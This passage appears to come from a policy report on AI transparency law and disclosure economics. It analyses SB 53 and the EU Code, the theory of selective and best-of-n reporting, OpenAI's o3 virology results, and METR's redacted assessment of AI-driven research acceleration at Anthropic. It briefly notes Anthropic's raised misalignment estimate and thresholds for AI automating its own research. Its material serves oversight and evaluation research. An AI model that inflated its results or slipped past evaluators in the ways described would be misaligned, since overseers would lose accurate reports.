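ONC's argument about clinical utility is weak. Nobody had shown the cards to be useful, but nobody appears to have tested them either, and two years is a short time for hospitals to change how they buy and monitor software. A clinician mid-shift probably wouldn't read 31 attributes. The committee that decides whether to switch a tool on is more likely to read them, and a study of clinical outcomes could easily miss any benefit to its decisions. Hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts, though a small hospital has little leverage over a large vendor.

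### What frontier AI laws make public

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its disclosure duties mainly concern models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold for similar duties at a tenth of that, 10²⁵. Chae and colleagues point out that these duties mostly don't cover smaller models, however many people download them.

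The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives more detail on what companies that sign it must do. The table compares it with the Californian act.

| Information | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The developer publishes it | The developer must keep one and review it at least every 12 months |
| Changes to the framework | The developer publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change | The developer writes a changelog of how and why it changed, and sends each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days |
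| New models | The developer publishes a transparency report | The developer writes a model report, which must describe how it has used the model and expects to use it |
| Risks from using models inside the company | The developer sends quarterly summaries to the authorities | The model report must include use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models |

The public therefore sees more under the Californian act, at least in principle, while the AI Office sees changes sooner. New York's RAISE Act also involves reports that go to regulators rather than the public, and Charnock and colleagues expect those reports to cover internal use.

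The public record is likely to be least complete on internal use. Charnock and colleagues note that neither the Californian act nor the Code specifies which facts about internal use a developer must disclose, or which of them it must make public. A company could describe its internal use as "coding and research assistance" and leave out how long its models work without supervision.

Secrecy rules also differ. California makes developers account for their redactions, so readers at least learn that something is missing. The trial registry keeps confidential whether a trial is part of a new drug application, and outsiders sometimes need that fact to determine whether the law applies. DeVito and colleagues left such trials out of their count, and some sponsors of these trials may have broken the law without anyone outside the government being able to tell.

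### Early evidence from AI companies

The best available evidence on the new AI duties concerns changes to safety frameworks. Zhu compared revisions made before and after January 1, 2026, when the Californian act took effect. Companies failed to clearly announce 60% of material changes in the three earlier revisions and 67% in the five later ones. The share of material changes that went completely unmentioned rose from 23% to 35%.

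This doesn't show that the law made matters worse. The later group includes Meta, Microsoft and the Korean company Naver, none of which appears in the earlier one. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind have revisions on both sides of the date, and Anthropic's rate rose while Google DeepMind's fell. There are too few revisions to say more than that no large improvement is visible.

The wording of the duties may explain why. California requires a justification, which a company can supply by explaining its general thinking without listing what it changed. The EU requires a changelog, but an entry such as "safeguard requirements are now less prescriptive" would arguably meet that duty without identifying which safeguard was removed.

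xAI's record raises a harder question. Between December 2025 and June 2026 the company made 44 material changes to its framework, and 24 of them weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. As with its earlier revisions, it published no account of them. If the changes amount to a "material modification", the Californian act required a justification. But the act doesn't define the term, and Zhu looked at changes to single commitments, whereas the act refers to the framework as a whole. Zhu does not accuse xAI of a breach, and only a regulator or a court could settle the point.

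Anthropic responded to the new duties with a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, which promises a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update. This goes slightly beyond the Californian wording. The changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three from the site that hosts the framework, so readers can't check the reported changes against the earlier texts. Anthropic also moved its commitments on security audits from its older, voluntary policy to the framework, and didn't mention the move when it announced the policy's revision. Someone who followed only the voluntary policy would have concluded that the commitments had disappeared.

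### Which features of a law matter

These laws differ most clearly in how exactly they define what must be reported. Before the 2017 rule, researchers measuring compliance with the trial law counted some trials that it didn't cover, so sponsors could fairly dispute results such as a 2015 study's figure of 13.4% for on-time reporting. Once the rule defined covered trials by fields in the registry, DeVito and colleagues could check more than 300,000 entries with software that anyone could inspect. The 31 source attributes were also fairly specific. The Californian act's term "material modification" is less specific, closer to the trial law before 2017.

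Exact definitions also let more people check compliance. The Bennett Institute's *Who’s sharing their clinical trial results?*, a University of Oxford website, lists overdue trials by sponsor and was still updating weekly in November 2026. The institute started it because the FDA wasn't tracking compliance publicly. The EU's AI Office is well placed to do something similar for AI frameworks, because it receives every update from the companies that signed the Code. Zhu points out that it could already calculate how much each company leaves unannounced.

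Whether anyone expects to pay a fine has mattered more than its size. A maximum of $15,107 a day would worry almost any university, but the on-time rate stayed near 40% while the FDA imposed no fines. For hospital software, the pressure came from certification, which developers need to sell to hospitals in Medicare's data-sharing programmes. That may well have been a stronger incentive than an unused fine, but there is no way to tell without data on the cards.

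Breaches of the trial law are unusually easy for the public to see, because sponsors register a trial when it begins and a missing result is noticeable a few years later. The public could similarly notice if a new AI model went on sale without a transparency report, but they may not know that a model used only inside a company exists. Developers could partly fix this by registering large training runs or internal deployments when they begin, even if they kept the details confidential until later. The Oxford site has named late sponsors for years, yet nearly a third of trials still have no results, which suggests that a public register of AI models would also need a regulator willing to write to the companies on it.

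## Theory and laboratory experiments on reading silence

Laws that force developers to publish would be largely unnecessary if readers always assumed the worst about anything left out. Developers with good results would publish to avoid suspicion, and no developer would gain by staying silent. Two economists made this argument in 1981. Later theorists worked out when it fails, and laboratory experiments suggest that many people are less suspicious of missing information than they should be.

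### Why disclosure should become complete

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, asked whether a seller with no competitors could mislead buyers by withholding information. In one example, the seller offers a box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller may label it vaguely but may not lie. If the label says "at least six", buyers should conclude that the box contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If there is no label, they should assume the box is empty.

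The same reasoning applies to test results. Suppose developers' results are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and readers credit each silent developer with the average result of all the silent ones. If nobody published, readers would assume 50, so every developer above 50 would do better by publishing. That leaves the developers between 0 and 50, whose average is 25, so those above 25 publish too. The next cutoff is 12.5, and the seventh is below 1. Economists call this unravelling. A developer who works through this reasoning in advance will publish at once.

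Milgrom (1981) reached the same conclusion in *Good News and Bad News* about a salesman who can conceal any of his data but can't misreport it. A buyer who hears that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard may infer that it doesn't exceed it by much. By the same logic, someone who reads that a model refuses "most" harmful requests should assume that it refuses barely more than half.

Grossman wanted to know whether buyers need a law that requires disclosure as well as a law against lying. If unravelling works, the law against lying is enough. But the average company in the 2025 transparency index earned only about 40 of 100 points, so at least one of the argument's assumptions must fail for AI developers. The main ones are:

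- Disclosure is free.
- Readers can verify whatever the developer publishes.
- Readers know that the developer has the result.
- Readers know which results are good, and the developer wants to look as good as possible.
- Readers are sceptical about silence, and developers expect them to be.

### Costs and claims that nobody can check

Grossman contrasts the number of oranges in a box, which anyone can count, with a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world". The doctor's claim is too vague to check, but a seller in this position can offer a warranty instead. For example, a lawyer who charges $10,000 for a win and $1,000 for a loss doesn't need to explain every past case to a client. The simplest version of this argument assumes that the buyer can't affect the chance of failure, which is rarely true of AI products.

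Disclosure costs have a more predictable effect. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* sets out the standard model, in which a company discloses only if its result beats the value of silence by more than the cost. Suppose disclosure costs the equivalent of 10 points on the 0 to 100 scale. If everyone below a cutoff T stays silent, readers assume that silent developers scored T/2. A developer at the cutoff does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so T − 10 = T/2, and T is 20. At a cost of 50 points or more, nobody publishes.

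However, *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) finds that a cost stops unravelling only if disclosing would leave some companies worse off than if readers assumed the worst about them. A fixed cost of 10 points would do this to a developer with a result of 5, but a cost equal to a tenth of the result would not, because that developer would still keep 4.5 points.

A missing date can also be a sign that a result is old. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) models people who hold accurate observations of something that keeps changing and can pay to certify how recent their observations are. People with fresh observations may pay, while those with sufficiently old ones stay silent. An undated safety test may therefore describe a much older version of the AI model than the reader supposes.

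A company that withholds results isn't always hiding bad ones. Smith describes models in which a company hides good results because they would attract competitors, and another in which a company discloses its results only when they are moderate. An AI developer may face a similar conflict over a high score on a biology test, which could impress customers but alarm regulators.

### When readers can't tell whether a test was run

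Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when competitors couldn't use it. One answer is that investors don't know whether the managers have it. A company with bad news can then pass for one with no news, and a company with no news can't prove that it has none.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a developer has no result, and that having one is unrelated to quality. Out of 100 developers, 50 have nothing to publish, and their average quality is 50. The other 50 have results spread evenly from 0 to 100. If those below a cutoff T stay silent, there are T/2 of them, with an average result of T/2. Readers who know all this will credit each silent developer with the average of the two groups. At the cutoff, a developer's own result equals that average:

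T = (50 × 50 + T/2 × T/2) / (50 + T/2)

Multiplying out gives T² + 200T − 10,000 = 0, so T = 100(√2 − 1), or about 41.4.

Developers with results below about 41 therefore stay silent. Their results average 20.7, but readers rate them at 41.4. Their silence also pulls the rating of developers who never ran the test down to 41.4, although the true average for that group is 50. The readers have made no mistake and are right on average, but they overrate every developer that is hiding a result.

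For any other chance p that no result exists, the same steps give a cutoff of T = 100√p / (1 + √p). The table shows how the cutoff changes with p.

| Chance that a developer has no result | Results below this stay hidden | Share of all developers that are silent | Share of silent developers that have a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 10% | 90% |
| 10% | 24 | 32% | 68% |
| 25% | 33 | 50% | 50% |
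| 50% | 41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 49 | 95% | 5% |

Even a 1% chance that the test never happened lets developers hide the worst 9% of results. But silence is then much stronger evidence of a bad result, since nine in ten silent developers are hiding one. An omission is therefore more suspicious when the company reported the same test for its previous model than when few companies run the test. The companies that stopped answering questions in the transparency index fall into the first category.

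The calculation assumes that chance determines whether a developer has a result, but a developer that expects a bad result can decide not to run the test. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) describes later theoretical models in which the sender chooses what evidence to gather. If developers that expect bad results avoid testing, those without results are worse than average, and readers should give silence less credit than the table implies.

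Outsiders can sometimes prompt a developer to publish a hidden result they haven't seen. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, observe that managers may break their silence after investors learn bad news from another source. Suppose a developer has a result of 30 and keeps quiet because readers assume 41. If an outside test then lowers that expectation to 20, the developer gains by publishing the 30. If the result predates the outside test, readers learn that the developer had withheld it.

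Smith thinks that costs usually explain silence when managers clearly have the information, and that Dye's model suits clinical trials, where outsiders may not know whether a result has arrived. Both explanations apply to AI. A company knows how much computing power it rented, so ignorance can't explain a missing figure unless the supplier withheld the data. It is much harder for outsiders to tell whether the company tested a new model for bias.

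Smith notes that managers also publish unfavourable forecasts more often than these models predict, perhaps to build a reputation for candour or to avoid lawsuits over late disclosure. OpenAI's publication of the racial gap in its child-safety classifier is also hard to explain if developers care only about their immediate image.

### How people read silence in experiments

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, tested the argument in a simple game. The sender sees a number and can reveal or withhold it, but can't lie. The receiver then guesses the number and earns more for a more accurate guess. The sender earns more when the receiver guesses high, whatever the true number.

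Montero and Sheth, in *Naivety about hidden information*, used this design's number range and payoffs in a later experiment. The numbers run from 1 to 5 and are equally likely. An exact guess earns the receiver 110 points and a guess off by one earns 90, with steeper losses for larger errors. The sender earns 110 for a guess of 5 and 90 for a guess of 4. If unravelling worked, every sender with a 2 or more would reveal it, and receivers would guess 1 whenever they saw a blank.

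Jin and colleagues found that senders disclosed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. The more a sender expected to gain from the receiver's trust, the more the sender withheld, and senders' expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about silence. Suppose, for example, that everyone with a 1 or 2 stays silent. The average hidden number is then 1.5, so a receiver who guesses 3, the middle of the full range, is 1.5 too high.

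Receivers lacked scepticism about silence when they didn't get repeated feedback, which suggests that people can learn to distrust it by finding out what senders withheld. Readers of AI documentation seldom get such feedback. A hospital that buys a product with no published results for women may never learn whether the vendor tested it on women or what the vendor found.

Montero and Sheth tried to make receivers more sceptical in other ways. Their participants played 30 rounds, with two receivers for each sender. In one version, the receivers could discuss the case in an online chat for up to a minute before guessing separately. In another, the sender was a restaurant owner deciding whether to display a hygiene rating, and the receivers were customers. Neither change significantly affected what receivers guessed or believed about hidden numbers. In every version, receivers overestimated the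 average hidden number, even though they were paid for accurate beliefs.

Senders were partly at fault too. Montero and Sheth found that those with middling numbers would have earned more by disclosing more often, given how receivers guessed. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann attribute incomplete disclosure to people thinking only a few steps ahead. In the example with results from 0 to 100, a developer who follows the argument for only two steps will see why developers with results above 25 should publish, but not why those above 12.5 should. This suggests that some developers with decent results stay silent by mistake, so readers shouldn't assume that every omission hides something terrible.

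Model cards cover many subjects, and a developer may report some and omit others. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* studies this kind of selective disclosure using products with several attributes. Senders expected receivers to be more suspicious about the attributes they left out, particularly when they disclosed only one. Receivers did not become more suspicious, and they failed to see that the choice to reveal one attribute could be informative about the others. Someone who reads a model card with ten pages of coding results and nothing on child safety could make the same mistake.

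Hagenbach and Perez-Richet, in *Communication with Evidence in the Lab*, give a more favourable picture. Their senders could disclose part of what they knew. Those whose interests matched the receiver's disclosed everything, while others were vague. Receivers took the evidence into account, and they did better in games where the senders' incentives formed no loops. A loop exists, for example, when A would like to pass for B and B would like to pass for A. There are no loops in the simple case where every developer wants to look better than it is, so readers should find it comparatively easy to work out who would be vague and why. These findings are compatible with the others, since a receiver can use the available evidence well and still be too trusting about what is missing.

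Developers can keep poor results hidden even when only a minority of readers are trusting. Suppose that half of readers assume a score of 50 for any silent developer, and the other half work out the average of the hidden results, T/2, where T is the cutoff below which developers stay silent. Silence then earns a developer an average credit of (50 + T/2)/2, which equals T when T is about 33. The hidden results average about 17, so the trusting readers overestimate them by about 33 points on average. If only a quarter of readers are trusting, the cutoff falls to 20.

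Other favourable information can make this worse. In *When Public Signals Backfire* (Chen and Jin, 2026), receivers saw a public signal related to the sender's private information. The more favourable the signal, the less senders disclosed and the higher receivers guessed when senders stayed silent. In the example above, if a developer's good reputation leads trusting readers to assume 70 instead of 50, the cutoff rises from 33 to about 47. Chen and Jin found that the signal could leave receivers less informed than if they had never seen it. The loss was greatest when the signal was reliable enough to change people's minds but not to replace disclosure.

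It is hard to say how well these results carry over to professional readers. An auditor or a hospital committee has more experience and more at stake than someone guessing a number. But participants in the Montero and Sheth experiment saw a blank where the number should have been and knew the sender had left it there on purpose. Readers of a 200-page system card have to notice an omission before they can be sceptical about it.

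### Reporting only the best of several attempts

A developer can also mislead readers with an accurately reported result. Suppose it tests ten equally good versions of a model and publishes only the highest score. Each score is the true value plus some random error, so the highest tends to exceed the true value. The same thing happens when a company tests private variants on a public leaderboard and publishes only the best one.

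If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the size of the bias depends only on the number of attempts and the amount of noise. The probability that all n errors fall below x standard deviations is Φ(x)ⁿ, where Φ(x) is the probability for one error. The average of the largest error is therefore:

E(n) = ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

Here φ is the bell curve itself, and the integral runs over all values of x. The table gives the answers and an example in which the true score is 70% and the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points.

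| Attempts | Average excess of the best score, in standard deviations | Average published score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 71.1% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 72.3% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 73.1% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 74.0% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 75.0% |

Most of the bias comes from the first few attempts, so even a rough count is worth having. A reader who believes there was one attempt when there were ten will overestimate the score by about 1.5 standard deviations, compared with less than 0.5 for a reader who believes there were ten when there were 27.

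Reporting the best of several attempts inflates scores much more on small tests, because their results are noisier. For a model that gets half the questions right, the best of ten attempts would exceed the true score by about 13 percentage points on a 33-question test and 4 on a 300-question test. When a lower number is better, as with the rate of harmful answers, a developer can report the lowest of ten attempts, which would understate the true rate.

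The correction is smaller if the attempts share some of their errors, for instance because every version was tested on the same unusually easy questions. If half the variance is shared, selecting the best of ten adds about 1.1 standard deviations instead of 1.5, though easy questions would still raise all ten scores.

Real versions of a model also differ in quality, so the best score may partly reflect a better model. Suppose the versions' true scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the same as the noise. The best of ten will then score about 4.4 points above the average version. Luck accounts for half of that gain, so a customer should expect the winning version to perform about 2.2 points worse than advertised.

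Selective reporting needn't mislead a reader who knows how many results there were. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the seller's results. The seller reports the best ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. If a developer says that 90%, 88% and 85% were its top three scores out of ten, readers know that the other seven were 85% or lower. If it doesn't give the total, the three scores could be its only results or the best of a hundred. Milgrom's main result avoids this problem by assuming that buyers can verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know".

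Cutting off the start of a record has a similar effect. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) considers traders whose records begin with a private trial period of unknown length. Because investors don't know the start date, a trader with poor early returns can leave them out and pass for someone who started later.

These practices also harm honest developers. If readers expect everyone to publish the best of ten attempts, they will subtract 1.5 standard deviations even from a score that a developer got in a single attempt. According to *Private Experimentation*, a 2009 model by Henry shows that a sender whose effort is hidden may do extra research to offset readers' suspicion of selective reporting.

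### The facts that would let readers correct for silence

Readers need different facts for each problem.

| Problem | What the reader needs to know | How to use it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer may not have run the test | Whether a result exists, and when the developer got it | If it exists, treat silence as evidence of a bad result. If not, rely on what is known about similar models |
| Disclosure is costly | What the cost is and roughly how large | Estimate the cutoff below which publishing isn't worth it |
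| The developer published the best of several attempts | The number of attempts, the noise in each, and how far the versions really differ | Subtract the expected luck from the score |
| The record may leave out early results | When testing began | Check whether the published results cover the whole period |
| Readers are too trusting | What later came to light about developers that had stayed silent | Replace the overall average with the average of the silent |

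Developers could supply several of these facts without publishing the result, for example in a dated list of the tests they ran, with the number of attempts at each. But a developer could leave a test off the list as easily as it leaves a result out of a system card. Readers could rely on the list only if the developer registered its tests before running them, or if an auditor with access to its records confirmed that the list was complete.

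## Cases where a fuller record could be compared with the published one

To judge how much an omission matters, someone has to see what the developer left out. Outsiders occasionally can, such as when a drug regulator holds trials that never reached a journal, a test's creators run it again in a different form, or a company lets an evaluator read its internal data. Two AI cases have enough evidence to examine closely: a virology test of OpenAI's o3, and Anthropic's account of how much AI has sped up its own research.

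A document can mislead in several ways without containing a false figure.

| What the developer does | What readers see | How they are likely to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves some results unpublished | Mostly favourable results | They overestimate the average |
| Changes the test | A correct score on a different test | They compare scores that don't measure the same thing |
| Selects the best of several results | One correct score | They mistake luck for ability |
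| Summarises without giving the data | A verdict | They can't tell how close the verdict was, or whether the evidence supports it |

### Results that stay unpublished

Before the 2007 law on trial results, companies either did not publish or misleadingly interpreted more than half of the unfavourable trials of one set of neurological and psychiatric drugs.

This leads to two separate errors. Suppose a company runs ten trials of the same size. In five, the drug beats a placebo by 0.4 standard deviations, which counts as a success. In the other five it beats the placebo by only 0.1, which doesn't. The true average effect is 0.25, and half the trials succeeded. If three of the weak trials stay unpublished, readers see five successes in seven trials (71%) and an average effect of 0.31, about a quarter too high. If the researchers also describe one of the two remaining weak trials as a success,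 the apparent success rate rises to 86%, but the average effect doesn't change. A reader who pools the published effects will therefore avoid the error caused by the misdescribed trial, but not the one caused by the missing trials.

Nobody keeps a comparable file on hospital software, so the fuller record has to come from hospitals that test a product on their own patients. In such tests, Epic's sepsis model had a pooled AUROC of 0.65, which means it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it about 65% of the time. A model can do well at the hospitals where its developers tested it and badly elsewhere, so a poor outside result doesn't prove that the vendor hid anything, but a buyer needs to know where the vendor got its own figure.

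### A change of test

OpenAI's April 2025 report on o3 included the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model troubleshoots problems in laboratory protocols. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, so a reader would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this kind of troubleshooting.

SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a harder form in which the model has to identify every correct answer. The published results showed no difference between o3 and o1, but when SecureBio later ran both models on the harder form, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

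Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier form may be saturated, meaning it no longer separates stronger models from weaker ones. The harder form can still bring out a difference. Suppose each question has five statements, and the model must judge all five correctly to score. A model that judges each statement correctly 81% of the time will get about 35% of the questions right (0.81⁵), and one that is correct 85% of the time will get about 44% (0.85⁵). A gap of four points on single statements becomes nine points on whole questions. On the easier form, both models might recognise the one right answer equally often and still differ in how well they judge the rest.

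OpenAI does not seem to have concealed anything here. It stated which form it had used, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out. The set of questions had also changed slightly by then. But OpenAI did not warn readers how the format might affect the result, although it clearly explained this for ProtocolQA, another test in the same report, which it had changed from multiple choice to open-ended questions. Without confidence intervals, readers also couldn't tell whether two equal scores were compatible with a real improvement.

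Changing the threshold instead of the test can have a similar effect. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that can "significantly help" people who want to cause harm, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that its models may give such people significant uplift but don't meet the new threshold. The same finding could well have met the old one. Someone who compared only the verdicts in successive reports would miss the change in threshold.

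### Anthropic's reports on its own acceleration

Anthropic's risk reports include a section on the risks of automating AI research. If AI helps build its successors, each generation could arrive sooner than the last, and people would have less time to test it. Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but not how fast its research is going.

In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR found that the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including internal tests of AI research ability, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a staff survey on the use of models. Anthropic summarised the results but did not publish the underlying data. The report contained no redactions that Anthropic had asked METR to comment on, so a reader who looked only for redactions would have missed most of what was left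 out.

METR (2026) judged in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and lack of detailed questions. METR's own research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

The next report came out in August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) says that Anthropic still considered the most serious risks low, but had raised its estimate for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also reported signs that automated research was accelerating, and in the public version it described the speed-up as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

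METR read a private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes from both the public and private versions. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration factor was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

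The numerical gap is tiny, and the public wording was accurate if the central estimate was right. But "not yet by a factor of 2" is equally true of 1.2 and 1.97, so readers can't tell which is meant. Someone who followed Grossman's advice about vaguely labelled boxes would have correctly assumed a figure just under two. The experiments on silence suggest many people would have guessed lower. METR judged that the report understated the acceleration and that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

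The difference mattered because Anthropic had attached consequences to that number. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the threshold in the company's safety framework of July 2026. Anthropic meets it when two things are true:

- It observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
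- The speed-up is plausibly due to AI and not to growth in computing power or other inputs.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on July 15 were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public summary gave the main conclusion but left out how uncertain Anthropic was about the threshold.

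Readers without access to the private version had to trust that Anthropic had included what mattered in the published one. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* praised the company for disclosing alarming facts it could have withheld, and called Anthropic's report a moderately positive update "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can demand an outside audit of these reports, but The Next Web noted that the trust had not asked for one.

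### What METR found inside the company

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, and that METR held around fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

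METR's central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one, and its team was not unanimous. The figures in the table, including this one, don't all measure the same thing, and some of the difference between the August and October figures may reflect real progress.

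| Source | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August | Significant, but less than 2 |
| Anthropic's private version of the report | Just below 2, plausibly above it |
| METR's calculation from one indicator in the private version | 1.97 |
| METR's main benchmark analysis, October | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's overall judgement, October | About 2 |

METR had information the public lacked, including how unreleased models performed. Anthropic had an internal system, "Model 2", that appeared to be more powerful than its best public model and that it did not plan to release. For models like this, METR used the date on which most Anthropic employees got access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who plotted only the public models could see steady progress with a single jump at the release of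 Mythos. That reading is much harder to defend when the internal models are included. Adding the most recent ones raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an Anthropic system card, to 1.9. Withholding these results made progress look slower, whereas in the drug trials withholding results made a product look better than it was.

METR's benchmark analysis also shows how much room there is to select a convenient result. A company can test many private variants on a public leaderboard and publish only the best score, but an analyst can also select a result by changing assumptions, without running another test. METR's estimate is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on choices such as how task difficulty is distributed, and METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally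 well. When it included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR published the whole range, but a company could have published only 1.1 to reassure regulators or only 2.9 to impress investors, and either would have been a real result of a defensible analysis.

The baseline is another source of uncertainty, because an ordinary rate of progress after October 2025 would look like acceleration if Anthropic had progressed unusually slowly before then. Anthropic's threshold partly reduces this problem by using the fastest sustained earlier rate, so a figure of two against METR's baseline does not necessarily mean that Anthropic has met the threshold.

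### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR stated that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed these details because they were confidential and could help other AI developers move faster.

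METR included a table of what it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists the missing items as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. Its assessment therefore shares some of the weakness METR criticised in Anthropic's February report, although readers know roughly what is missing and an outsider has seen it.

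The redactions do not look like an attempt to suppress bad news, since METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, including its criticism of the August report. The stated reason is also plausible for estimates of algorithmic progress, which a competitor could use to decide where to concentrate its effort. That reason is harder to judge for the other items without seeing them. Mowshowitz infers that the published benchmarks are only the part of the case METR was allowed to make, and that the full case is stronger. That may be right, but METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain how to put it together.

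Another gap arose midway through the project, before METR had written anything, when Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving capabilities. METR had not yet reached a conclusion about this, and readers know about the cancelled check only because METR disclosed it.

The missing evidence matters most to people who want to forecast what happens next. METR estimated that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but most of its reasons are not public. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report, tried to work out what a doubling implies for Anthropic's researchers. Her argument has three steps:

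1. Progress depends on both better algorithms and more computing power for training. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast to double the overall rate. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power is fixed, a speed-up of g requires g² times as much effective labour. Two to three times therefore becomes four to nine.
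3. The easiest improvements run out sooner when research goes faster, so the figure has to keep rising. Cotra's rough estimate for today is ten.

Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which seems to fit the estimate of four to nine. But METR treated these polls as very loose evidence, and the second step of the estimate squares a number, which magnifies any error in it. If algorithms were improving only 1.3 times as fast, that step would give 1.7. Anthropic's redactions included data on bottlenecks and algorithmic progress, which could narrow that range.

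### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic did not dispute METR's findings. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety framework, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to Brinsa. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

Around the time METR published its assessment, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra thought METR's evidence showed that Anthropic had already met it.

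A committee of the British parliament then asked Anthropic about the basis for the redactions. In a December 4 letter, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, replied that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but refused to give the committee the full report or the redacted material. White accepted that this would make it hard for outsiders to check METR's work, and called it a trade-off that the company continued to assess.

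The risk of helping competitors is a good reason not to publish the evidence, but a weaker reason to withhold it from a legislature, which could agree to read it in confidence. White does not explain in the letter why that would be unacceptable. For now, METR is the only outside body known to have examined this evidence, and it depends on companies' goodwill for future access, a concern METR itself raised. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work.

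*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving developers only a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information. It also recommends that evaluators keep editorial control, so that a company can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and that they state whether any redaction is material to the conclusions. METR did state this in November, but Anthropic's right to redact covered all non-public information, which is much broader than the paper proposes.

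### Why known cases can't give a rate

Counting cases like these doesn't show how often AI companies leave out something important. Suppose developers publish 1,000 documents, and 100 of them (10%) omit a fact that would change a careful reader's judgement. Outsiders see the fuller record for only 30 documents, mostly because something made them suspicious, and find such an omission in 20. Dividing 20 by the 30 comparisons gives a rate of 67%, while dividing it by all 1,000 documents gives 2%. Nobody could correct either estimate without knowing how outsiders came to see those 30 records.

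These cases can also understate how much companies withhold, because companies mostly decide whether to give evaluators access, and those with the most to hide have the least reason to agree. The criticism of Anthropic's August report was possible because Anthropic had given METR the private version. A company that refused such access would not face comparable criticism.

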